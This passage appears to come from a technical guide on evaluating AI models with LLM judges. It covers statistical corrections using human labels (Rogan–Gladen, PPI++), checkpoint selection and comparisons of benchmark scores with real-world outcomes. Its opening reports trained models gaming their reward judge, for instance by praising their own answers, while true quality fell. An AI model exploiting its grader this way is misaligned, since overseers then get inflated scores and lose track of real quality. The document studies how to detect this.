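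The onset ranged from step 68 (blessings in medical answers) to step 478 (self-praise in instruction following). Features that good answers already tended to contain in the first 60 steps were exploited sooner, although six runs are too few to establish a general rule. A developer who checked the gold score only up to step 400 would have missed the self-praise in both kinds of task.

The model that learned to praise its own medical answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, while training with the clean judge alone raised the score to 47.4. However, the instruction-following model that praised itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a general test with an AI grader, while the cleanly trained model scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's grader rewards some of the same habits. A developer who used this test as the gold score would have seen an improvement.

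They also had an AI agent look for the onset in training logs that contained the proxy scores but not the clean ones. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Comparing early and late high-scoring answers is therefore a useful supplement to a gold score, at least when there is a single, visible habit to find.

### A procedure for a training run

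1. Before training, choose a few hundred prompts that will stay out of the training data, preferably from a different source. Fix the gold judge's exact version, its instructions, the rubric, the sampling settings and the limit on answer length.
2. Score the original model with both judges to get the baseline gap.
3. Save the model and its answers to the gold prompts at about 20 evenly spaced points. If a company later withdraws the gold judge, the developer can have a new judge regrade all the saved answers. Switching judges partway through would put a false step in the curve.
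4. At each point, record the proxy score, the gold score and the average answer length. At every fourth or fifth point, also have the gold judge compare the answers with the original model's without a rubric.
5. Continue for several checkpoints after the gold score seems to have peaked, then return to the best version.

This much scoring is affordable. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge graded about a million answers (12,519 prompts, 16 answers each, five passes through the data). Having three panel models grade 300 answers at 20 checkpoints takes 18,000 calls. If each call cost 20 times as much as one to the training judge, the panel would add about 36% to the cost of grading, and a single gold judge would add about 12%.

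Noise makes the peak hard to locate. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score was 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350, with a lower score in between. A developer who took the highest score would choose step 350 because of a meaningless difference, after the model had exploited the judge for 100 more steps. Comparing checkpoints task by task, as with the anchor tasks, works better. If the gold verdict changes on 10% of 500 pass-or-fail tasks between two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 percentage points, so a fall of 4 points is clear evidence of decline.

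The developer can also average each checkpoint's gold score with those of its neighbours to reduce the noise from randomly generated answers. It should then choose the earliest checkpoint whose averaged score is within one standard error of the highest. When the peak is flat, this lowers the gold score very little and avoids unnecessary optimisation. Because the developer used the gold score to choose the checkpoint, it should report a score from sealed anchor tasks instead. It has to repeat this procedure for every run, since the gold score may peak at a different point in the next one.

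### Why a stronger AI judge is only an intermediate anchor

A gold judge from another company is outside the developer's generation loop, but it may share the training judge's errors, as in the earlier example where every judge passed clearly explained but wrong analyses. If it does, both scores will rise together during training and the gold score won't peak. A falling gold score is therefore a good reason to stop and investigate, but a rising one is much weaker evidence that the answers are improving.

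Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages a judge's success at identifying met and unmet criteria, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
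| Panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Panel when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel matched the experts better than the weak judge did, which supports the finding that training exploited the weak judge. But the panel matched them hardly any better than the strong training judge did. The panel rejected 15% to 28% of the new credits from the strong judge, and it may often have been wrong to do so. Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria, far more than their scores against the experts would suggest, so the members probably share some errors. Human experts also disagree with one another, and the panel's scores are within the range that other researchers have found between people.

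The experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models, which no one had optimised against these judges. A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do worse on answers from a model trained in ways that exploit its weaknesses. The developer should ask experts to grade a random sample of answers from its own run, taken from the original model, the apparent peak and the final checkpoint. If the experts also find that quality fell after the peak, the developer can trust the drop in the gold judge's scores for that run.

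## Correcting AI grades with a small sample of human labels

Expert grades on a random sample of answers can show that a judge is too lenient, and they can also be used to correct its score. The developer has the judge grade every answer and asks people to grade a few hundred of them. The answers with both a human label and an AI verdict form the calibration set. There are two main ways to combine this set with the judge's other verdicts. Both estimate the pass rate that people would have given if they had graded every answer, so any mistakes by the human graders remain in the result.

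### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a conference paper, adapt a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The method is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator after its inventors. It describes the judge by two numbers:

- Sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct answers that the judge passes.
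- Specificity, q0, is the share of wrong answers that the judge fails.

If the true pass rate is θ, the judge's raw pass rate will on average be

p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

The first term covers correct answers that the judge passes, and the second covers wrong answers that it also passes. Solving for θ gives the corrected pass rate:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of all answers, and in the calibration set it passes 95% of the correct answers (q1 = 0.95) and fails 70% of the wrong ones (q0 = 0.70). The corrected pass rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.65, or 76.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 769 would be correct, and the judge would pass about 731 of those and 69 of the 231 wrong ones, for a total of 800.

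This judge's raw score is too high when the true pass rate is below about 86%. Above that, the score is too low, because the model gives so few wrong answers that the judge mistakenly fails more correct answers than it passes wrong ones.

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. If the judge's error rates stay constant, the raw score changes by J times the change in the true pass rate, so it understates progress. Here, a real improvement of 10 points would look like 6.5 points. In the running example, the proxy score rose by 15 points while the anchor score rose by 3. Constant error rates can't explain the larger proxy gain, so either the error rates changed or the two sets of tasks became less alike.

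### Adding the average difference between people and the judge

Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, doesn't use error rates. It measures how much the judge's verdicts differ from the human labels on average and adds that difference to the judge's overall score:

estimate = judge's average over all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) in the calibration set

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People label 300 of those answers and pass 79%, while the judge passes 82% of the same 300. The human pass rate is 3 points lower than the judge's, so subtracting 3 points from 80% gives an estimate of 77%. The human labels alone would have given 79%. The corrected estimate is lower because the judge passed more of the 300 than of the full set, which shows that the 300 were slightly better than average.

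A refinement called PPI++ controls how much weight the judge gets:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average over all answers − judge's average in the calibration set)

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic version, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. In this example it is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 79 + 0.7 × (80 − 82) = 77.6%.

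Prediction-powered inference works with any judge, however bad, as long as the developer chose the labelled answers at random from the set being scored. The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows the share of correct answers to differ between the calibration set and the set being scored, but the judge must have the same sensitivity and specificity on both.

For example, the developer might have an old calibration set in which half of the answers are correct. With the same error rates as before, the judge passes 62.5% of that set, so the average difference is −12.5 points. Adding this difference to the new raw score of 80% gives 67.5%, which is far too low. The Rogan–Gladen estimator still gives 76.9%. Lee and colleagues also found in simulations that only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remained unbiased when the calibration set's accuracy differed from that of the answers being scored.

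### Comparing the precision of the methods

If the calibration set is random, both methods are valid and the developer can choose the more precise one. The preprint *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each. In the table, n is the number of human labels, of which n1 are for correct answers and n0 for wrong ones. N is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, D is the share of answers on which people and the judge disagree, and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts. The last column applies the formulas to the judge above, with n = 300 and N = 10,000.

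| Method | Variance of the estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | θ(1 − θ) / n | 2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/n0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/n1] / J² | 2.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | p(1 − p)/N + [D − (p − θ)²]/n | 1.9 points |
| PPI++ with the best λ | [θ(1 − θ)/n] × [1 − ρ²N/(N + n)] | 1.8 points |

Here the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than ignoring the judge altogether, because it estimates specificity from only about 69 wrong answers and then divides by J², which magnifies the error. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples its variance is always higher than that of prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that no other standard estimator beats PPI++ with the best λ for pass/fail verdicts. Fitting the pass rate and both error rates together by maximum likelihood is equally precise.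 *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a constrained version of this approach that can also allow for a judge whose accuracy varies by type of answer.

The difference is large when the judge is poor. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a random 10% of the votes as the human labels. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for the basic version and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the interval around the judge's raw score never contained the true value.

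Even the best of these results gives no reason to use the judges. The 41 to 49 human labels alone would have given an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula. The judges' J was only 0.14 to 0.46, too low to add anything useful. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the Rogan–Gladen estimator was no more precise than human labels alone with any of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier test for judges, even the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to make the estimator more precise than human labels alone.

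Their condition sets how accurate a judge must be for the Rogan–Gladen estimator to help. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it has graded an unlimited number of answers. Both must then be at least 85% if the true pass rate is 50%, and at least 89% if it is 80%.

### What a judge is worth in human labels

The formula for PPI++ gives a simple way to value a judge. As the number of judged answers grows without limit, n human labels become as informative as

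n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. This number is the effective sample size. With 300 labels and ρ² = 0.4, it is 300 / 0.6 = 500. If the judge has graded only T answers, including the labelled ones, the effective sample size is n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T)), which is smaller.

| ρ² | 300 labels, 1,000 answers judged | 300 labels, unlimited answers judged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 323 | 333 |
| 0.2 | 349 | 375 |
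| 0.4 | 417 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 462 | 600 |
| 0.8 | 682 | 1,500 |

Having the judge grade more answers helps less and less, because the size of the human-labeled calibration set limits how precisely we can estimate the judge's bias. When the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels (ρ²) is 0.4, 300 human labels combined with any number of AI grades can't give a more precise estimate than 500 human labels alone.

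Arawjo's (2026) preprint *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* turns this into rules of thumb based on simulations. A judge is worth using if ρ² is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the simulations, ρ² = 0.4 made each human label worth about 1.5 labels. The accompanying software, evalstats, reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels, and its main comparison function also requires at least 50 judged items.

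The thresholds don't account for the time labeling takes. If an expert needs two hours per label and the judge needs a few seconds per verdict, raising the effective sample size from 300 to 375 might still be worthwhile. The minimum of 15 labels protects only against badly miscalibrated statistics, so a result that meets it can still be imprecise. With 15 labels, the 95% interval for the judge in the example would be about 15 points either way.

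A small calibration set may not be enough to tell whether the judge's ρ² is above or below a threshold. If 50 labels give an estimate of 0.4, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65.

Developers often report a judge's agreement with people instead of ρ², and high agreement can be misleading. Suppose a model gets 95% of its answers right and a judge fails a random 5% of all the answers. The judge agrees with people on 90.5% of answers and has no overall bias. Yet its verdicts contain no information about which answers are wrong, so its ρ² is zero.

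Statistical tests on raw AI grades can also go wrong when the grades agree closely with human labels. Arawjo simulated comparisons between systems that did not differ, using judges with various biases. For several common agreement measures on five-point ratings, the tests found false differences most often when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate of false findings returned to its intended level only when agreement was above 0.99. This is probably because a noisy judge's random errors hide its bias, while a consistent judge makes even a small bias statistically significant. Correction with prediction-powered inference brought the rate close to its intended level, as long as the labelled items were a random sample.

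A judge's value also depends on the model it grades. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.82 has a ρ² of about 0.4 if half of the answers are correct, but only about 0.2 if 90% are. Its error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the answers it fails are correct. Developers can therefore expect a judge to become less useful as the model it grades improves.

### The limit when the judge is no better than the model

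Developers most want to evaluate new models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024; later published at a peer-reviewed conference) examines how much a judge can help in that case.

Dorner and colleagues first show that a judge's uncorrected errors can give the better model the lower score. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and then grades two better models by whether they match its answers. Both models get those 80 questions right. Of the other 20, Model A gets 5 right and Model B gets 10. Model A matches the judge on 95 questions and Model B on only 90, because a correct answer counts as a mismatch wherever the judge was wrong. When Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which scores 79% on the knowledge test MMLU, to supply the answer key for ten leading models, the resulting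 ranking was badly out of order.

A random set of human labels can remove this bias, but the question is how many labels the judge then saves. Dorner and colleagues prove that for pass-or-fail grades, no unbiased method can do better than PPI++, so 1/(1 − ρ²) is the largest possible gain. They then prove that

if 0.5 ≤ (judge's agreement with the true grades) ≤ (model's true score), then ρ² ≤ 0.5

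The gain is therefore at most 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A developer using such a judge still needs at least half as many human labels as it would without one, no matter how many answers the judge grades.

On yes-or-no questions, a judge's agreement with the true grades equals its own accuracy on the questions, so the condition means that the judge is no better at the task than the model. A judge covered by the theorem also adds little because it agrees with the true grades no more often than one that passes every answer without checking it. For example, if a model gets 80% of its answers right, a judge that passes them all agrees with the true grades 80% of the time.

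Such a judge can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it makes. Suppose a model gets 95 answers out of 100 right, and the judge rejects all five wrong answers and five correct ones. The judge agrees with the human labels 95% of the time, the same as the model's score, and ρ² is 0.47. Each human label then gives as much precision as nearly 1.9 labels would without the judge. The factor of two is an upper limit, and most judges fall well short of it.

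In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of expert-graded conversations, the possible gain stayed below two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Having the judge give a probability instead of a pass or fail helped somewhat, but the gain stayed below two for models at least as good as the judge. The models are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models a developer uses.

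The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, the maximum gain is four. Developers can sometimes get the judge to make fewer mistakes than the model by giving it something that makes judging easier than the task, such as an expert-checked answer key or, in the spreadsheet example, a program that recalculates the figures.

### Why a correction does not carry over to the next version

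Collecting new labels for every version of a model is expensive, so a developer may want to measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them. The Rogan–Gladen estimator allows this if only the true pass rate changes between versions. But training against a judge also changes its error rates, because the model learns to write wrong answers that the judge passes.

Suppose the developer keeps training the model from the earlier example, and its raw pass rate rises from 80% to 86%. The judge still has a sensitivity of 0.95, but it now catches only half of the wrong answers, so its specificity has fallen from 0.70 to 0.50. The correct estimate is (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.45, or 80.0%. If the developer still used the old specificity, the formula would give 0.56 / 0.65, or 86.2%.

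| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 76.9% | 80.0% | about 3 points |
| Raw score | 80.0% | 86.0% | 6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen with the old error rates | 76.9% | 86.2% | about 9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the old difference | 76.9% | 82.9% | 6 points |

The outdated Rogan–Gladen correction triples the real improvement, which makes it less accurate than the raw score's six-point gain. Wrong answers make up 20% of the total, and because specificity fell, the judge passes an extra 20% of them, which adds 4 points to the raw score. Dividing by the old J of 0.65 turns those 4 points into an error of more than 6.

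After the extra training, the judge's rate of agreement with people fell only from 89% to 86%, so a developer relying on this usual measure would see little sign of a problem. But the judge's ρ² fell from 0.47 to 0.27. As a result, 300 human labels that were worth up to 565 are now worth at most about 410.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a preprint, shows why no clever choice of method avoids the problem. Suppose a developer has labels only for model C and wants to use them with PPI++ to score model A:

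estimate for A = human average for C + λ × (judge's average for A − judge's average for C)

If the judge has the same error rates for both models, its average grades for the two differ by J times the difference in their true pass rates. The estimate is correct only if λ = 1/J, and with that value PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Using labels from another model always requires the judge to have the same error rates for both models, and any mismatch is divided by J.

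Fiedler tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two judges graded both models. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
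| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

With a shared calibration set, the Rogan–Gladen estimator ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence and exaggerated the gap. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, while Gemma 4 had 0.18 and 0.53.

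PPI++ with separate labels got the direction of the lead right but overstated its size, possibly because the sample of labelled questions was unlucky. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so it has the same sampling error. If both judges' corrections used the same questions, the two overestimates are not independent evidence against the method.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A clear difference is a good reason not to share a calibration set, but sharing isn't necessarily safe without one. On the mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero for both judges, and the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. Yet with the shared correction, Gemma appeared 5.7 to 8.9 points worse, with intervals that excluded zero.

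Checking whether the old error rates still apply can also take as many human labels as estimating new ones. To detect a fall in specificity from 0.70 to 0.50 with 80% power, a developer needs about 90 human-labeled wrong answers from each version. If 20% of the new version's answers are wrong, the developer has to label about 450 randomly chosen answers to find that many. The developer could use those labels to correct the new version's score directly, without assuming anything about the judge.

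Collecting new labels for each version is therefore the safer default, particularly if the judge's grades served as the training reward. The human graders can label both versions' answers to the same tasks, so that the developer can compare the versions task by task, as with the anchor tasks. A judge can also change when its provider updates it. A later section covers this and other causes of drift.

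### Deciding how many answers to label, and which ones

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026, preprint) treats the problem as a two-stage survey. The judge first grades every answer, then people grade a random subset. The developer decides in advance how likely each answer is to be selected for human grading.

Suppose a developer would need n* human labels to reach a certain precision without a judge. If the judge grades T answers in total, the number of labels needed with the judge is

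n = T(1 − ρ²) / (T/n* − ρ²)

With n* = 200, ρ² = 0.7 and 2,000 judged answers, the developer needs 65 labels. The number of labels can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many answers the judge grades. If ρ² were 0.4, 2,000 judged answers would only reduce the number of labels needed from 200 to 125.

The developer has to label a pilot sample before the main study to estimate ρ² for the formula. A small pilot gives an imprecise estimate, so it is safer to plan with a value from the lower end of its interval.

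The developer can save some more labels by dividing the answers into groups and labelling a larger share of the groups where the judge predicts human grades poorly. Kim cites research on empathy in conversations, where agreement between experts and AI judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 criteria. If human grades vary by the same amount in every group and every label costs the same, the share labelled in each group should be proportional to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and human grades in that group.

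In Kim's example, two groups have 500 answers each, with a ρ² of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match the precision of 200 human labels, the best plan uses 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second, or 94 in all. Labelling both groups at the same rate takes about 101, only about 7 more. Concentrating on the wrong group almost doubles that total, since a plan with 150 labels in the first group and 45 in the second needs 195 to reach the same precision.

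In Kim's examples, the largest saving over labelling both groups at the same rate was 12.9%, when ρ² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other. When the values were 0.6 and 0.3, the saving was barely 2%. A developer that doesn't know which groups its judge is weak on loses little by labelling at random, and can adjust the rates once it has enough labels to compare groups.

Unequal rates require weights. If an answer had a probability π of being labelled, the estimate becomes

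estimate = (1/T) × [sum of predicted human grades over all T answers + sum of (human grade − predicted grade) / π over the labelled answers]

The predicted grade can be the judge's own verdict or a better guess based on it. In Kim's example, each labelled answer counts about 15 times in the first group and about 8 times in the second. The estimate is valid even if the predictions are poor, because the developer set each answer's probability of being labelled and so knows it exactly. This no longer holds if people choose which answers to grade, for example by picking those that look interesting.

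The weights matter especially when the developer uses the judge's verdicts to form the groups. Labelling extra answers that the judge failed makes the judge look stricter than it is, so a developer can't put unweighted counts from such a sample into the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lee and colleagues recommend collecting unequal numbers of correct and wrong answers for that estimator, although nobody knows which answers are wrong until people have graded them. With the judge in the first example, their rule would give about 114 wrong answers and 186 correct ones out of 300 labels, and lower the standard error from 2.7 to 2.5 points.

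Every group needs some human labels, including the answers that the judge passes with the most confidence. A model that has learned to exploit the judge will produce its most harmful errors among those answers, such as the clearly explained but wrong analyses in the earlier example. If the developer never samples them, neither method can correct for these errors. The human graders should not see the judge's verdict, since they might defer to it and repeat its mistakes.

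## Checking scores against real-world outcomes

Human labels can correct an AI judge's score only as far as the human graders are right. Graders may pass an analysis that the customer later finds useless, for example because it answers a slightly different question. An outcome measure records what happened once someone used the work, such as whether the customer kept the analysis. Comparing scores with outcomes tests whether a higher score predicts anything that matters to users, which evaluators have to assume when they rely on anchor tasks and human labels.

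*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, a position paper (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026), collects more than two dozen cases from fields such as healthcare, education and software in which good scores did not lead to good results. One is the Epic Sepsis model, which hospitals used to detect a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal validation, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. In some of the cases, the harm appeared only after months or only in one group of users, so outcome measures need to track results over time and for separate groups. Because the paper collects failures, it can't show how often good scores mislead.

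Outcomes are also slow, noisy and easy to confound. Suppose customers send back 10% of the analyses in the running example, and the developer wants to know whether a new version has reduced this to 9%. By the same calculation as for anchor tasks, the developer needs about 14,000 analyses from each version to detect the difference with 80% power, and has to wait until customers have had time to complain. The comparison will still be misleading if the customers who switch to the new version first are more skilled than the others or give it harder work.

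### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and a program runs tests to check whether the change solves the problem. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether the people who maintain such projects would accept changes that pass these tests. Four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

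The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently reject a good deal of acceptable code, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

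These two differences imply an average test score of about 58% and an average acceptance rate of about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline. With 47 changes, the 68% baseline has a standard error of about 7 points, and shifting it by that much would change the gap by 3 or 4 points. The gap would still be at least 16 points at the lower end of the baseline's 95% interval.

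The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others because they broke different parts of the software or did not fix the problem. They also rated how close each change was to being acceptable. When METR counted every change rated at least 80% of the way to acceptable as a success, the models' scores were again about half of their automated scores, so the result doesn't depend only on reviewers' taste. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

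METR's study is strong evidence that the automated score overstates how much code maintainers would accept, but weak evidence that the gap is growing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's main caveat is that the agents had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. It does not claim that the models could not write acceptable changes, and it expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The maintainers' decisions were also hypothetical. They are a good prediction of an outcome, but nobody merged the code to see whether it worked.

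### A model withdrawn for 19 days

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026), a single-author preprint from November, uses a temporary loss of access to Claude Fable 5 as a natural experiment to study real decisions. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, and a US export control directive cut off all customers from June 12 until July 1. Most users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. The available model changed while the developers and their projects stayed the same.

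Hua collected public pull requests from GitHub, a code-sharing site. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting the change. Some pull request descriptions name the Claude model that helped write the code. Hua identified 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and had no pull requests naming Fable 5. The outcome was whether a pull request was merged within seven days.

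The comparison group allows for anything that affected all developers at the time, such as a public holiday. In simplified form, the calculation is

effect = (Fable 5 users' merge rate with access − their rate during the suspension) − (the comparison group's change between the same periods)

The full statistical model also adjusts for stable differences between developers and averages the periods before and after the suspension. It gave an effect of +1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

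That interval excludes an average gain of more than 4.3 points from access to Fable 5. During the suspension, these developers got about 92% of all their pull requests merged within a week, so a gain of 4.3 points would have cut the remaining 8% by about half. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between a model that made no difference and one that prevented half of these failures.

The uncertainty is even larger for the changes Fable 5 helped write. Its users named it in 82% of their pull requests before the suspension and 27% afterwards. After adjusting for this drop, Hua estimates an effect of +2.7 points per pull request written with Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. The upper end would mean nearly every failure had disappeared.

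Hua also studied five ordinary model upgrades, which gave a more precise estimate. Among 1,208 developers who switched to a new model, the merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). These developers chose to switch, so this was not a natural experiment. The merge rate also had little room to rise, because about 95% of their pull requests were merged within a week even before the upgrade. The number of merged pull requests per week, which has no such limit, rose by 2.4% relative to developers who did not switch. The interval was −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful increase in output is still possible.

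A merge is also a lenient test in these data. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, developers merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. METR's maintainers were judging other people's code, whereas a merge here mostly shows that a developer was satisfied with their own. It doesn't show whether the developer saved time or solved a harder problem. Hua acknowledges these limits and points out that the share merged within an hour, which started at about 75% and had room to rise, did not increase either. However, the interval for that estimate extended nearly 6 points in each direction.

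Hua favors the explanation that developers mostly give AI tasks the older model could already do. If so, the benchmark may have measured a real gain in capability that everyday work did not yet require. When a score rises but the outcome doesn't, there is reason to doubt that the higher score will benefit current users, but this doesn't prove that the score is wrong.

A simple comparison of the same data can mislead badly. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, 91.7% of pull requests naming Opus 4.8 were merged within a week, compared with 89.2% of those naming Fable 5, so a leaderboard based on merge rates would have put the lower-scoring model first. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank from 2.6 points to 0.9 and was no longer statistically significant. Most of the original difference came from which developers used each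 model and in which projects.

### A randomised trial in biology

Developers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to use a model or work without one. Biology is an important case because companies use test scores to judge whether a model could help untrained people do potentially dangerous laboratory work. A high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice with access to the model would succeed in a laboratory.

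In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 153 novices that tested whether access to models from mid-2025 helped them complete a set of laboratory tasks. Participants with access to the models were not significantly more likely to complete the whole set than those who had only the internet. This is evidence against the claim that high-scoring models already gave beginners a large practical advantage.

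A trial of this size can't rule out a moderate advantage. If about half of the participants succeed at a task, comparing two groups of roughly 76 people can reliably detect only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more. The result also applies only to the models that the participants used and may not hold for more capable successors. Repeating such a trial for every new model would be slow, so developers want to know when they can rely on a score instead.

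### When a change in the score predicts a change in the outcome

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial would take years to show whether patients live longer. They sometimes measure a surrogate instead, which is something they expect to predict the outcome. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), a preprint from Spotify, applies their methods to AI products.

A judge can agree with people on single answers and still be a poor surrogate for real-world outcomes. Suppose a company runs an AI assistant for customer support, and two changes to it each raise the judge's score by 5 points. One change corrects wrong instructions, so more customers solve their problem. The other adds accurate background that was missing, but customers give up before they reach the instructions. Human graders agree with the judge about both changes because they read every reply to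 the end, so the company can detect the harm from the second change only by looking at what customers do.

The company therefore needs to know whether changes in the score have predicted changes in the outcome before. Schultzberg calls this trial-level surrogacy. Each past change counts as one data point, with its effect on the score and its effect on the outcome. The second comes from an A/B test, in which the company randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. Once it has enough past changes of the same kind, it can choose an acceptable risk α, such as 10%, and apply this rule to a new one:

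- Ship the change if, given its effect on the score, the probability that it fails to improve the outcome is at most α.
- Kill the change if the probability that it improves the outcome is at most α.
- Otherwise, run an A/B test.

Schultzberg calculates these probabilities by assuming that the effects have a joint normal distribution. Let x be the new change's measured effect on the score, and e² the sampling variance of that measurement. Let S and Y be the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, V_S and V_Y the variances of the true effects, and C their covariance. Then

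predicted effect on the outcome: m = Y + C(x − S) / (V_S + e²)

remaining variance: v = V_Y − C² / (V_S + e²)

The company ships the change if m is at least 1.28 × √v, where 1.28 corresponds to a risk of 10%. Schultzberg's example uses S = 0.5, Y = 0.05, V_S = 4, V_Y = 0.09 and e = 1, all based on percentage points. The squared correlation between the true effects is 0.6, which makes C about 0.465.

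| Change in score | Predicted change in outcome | Probability of no improvement | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 points | +0.38 points | 4% | Ship |
| +2 points | +0.19 points | 19% | A/B test |
| −4 points | −0.37 points | 96% | Kill |

The limits are about +2.9 and −3.0 points. With these limits, the company can decide on 20% of changes without a test, shipping 14% and rejecting 6%. It still has to A/B test the other 80%, even though the score is quite a good surrogate.

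Both effects contain sampling noise, which can distort estimates of their relationship from past changes. In the example, noise would lower the observed squared correlation from 0.6 to 0.24, so a useful score could look nearly worthless. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling variances. The estimates also require many past changes. In simulations with a 5% risk limit, the rule exceeded the limit in 20% of cases when the company had 100 past changes to learn from, and in 6% of cases when it had 400.

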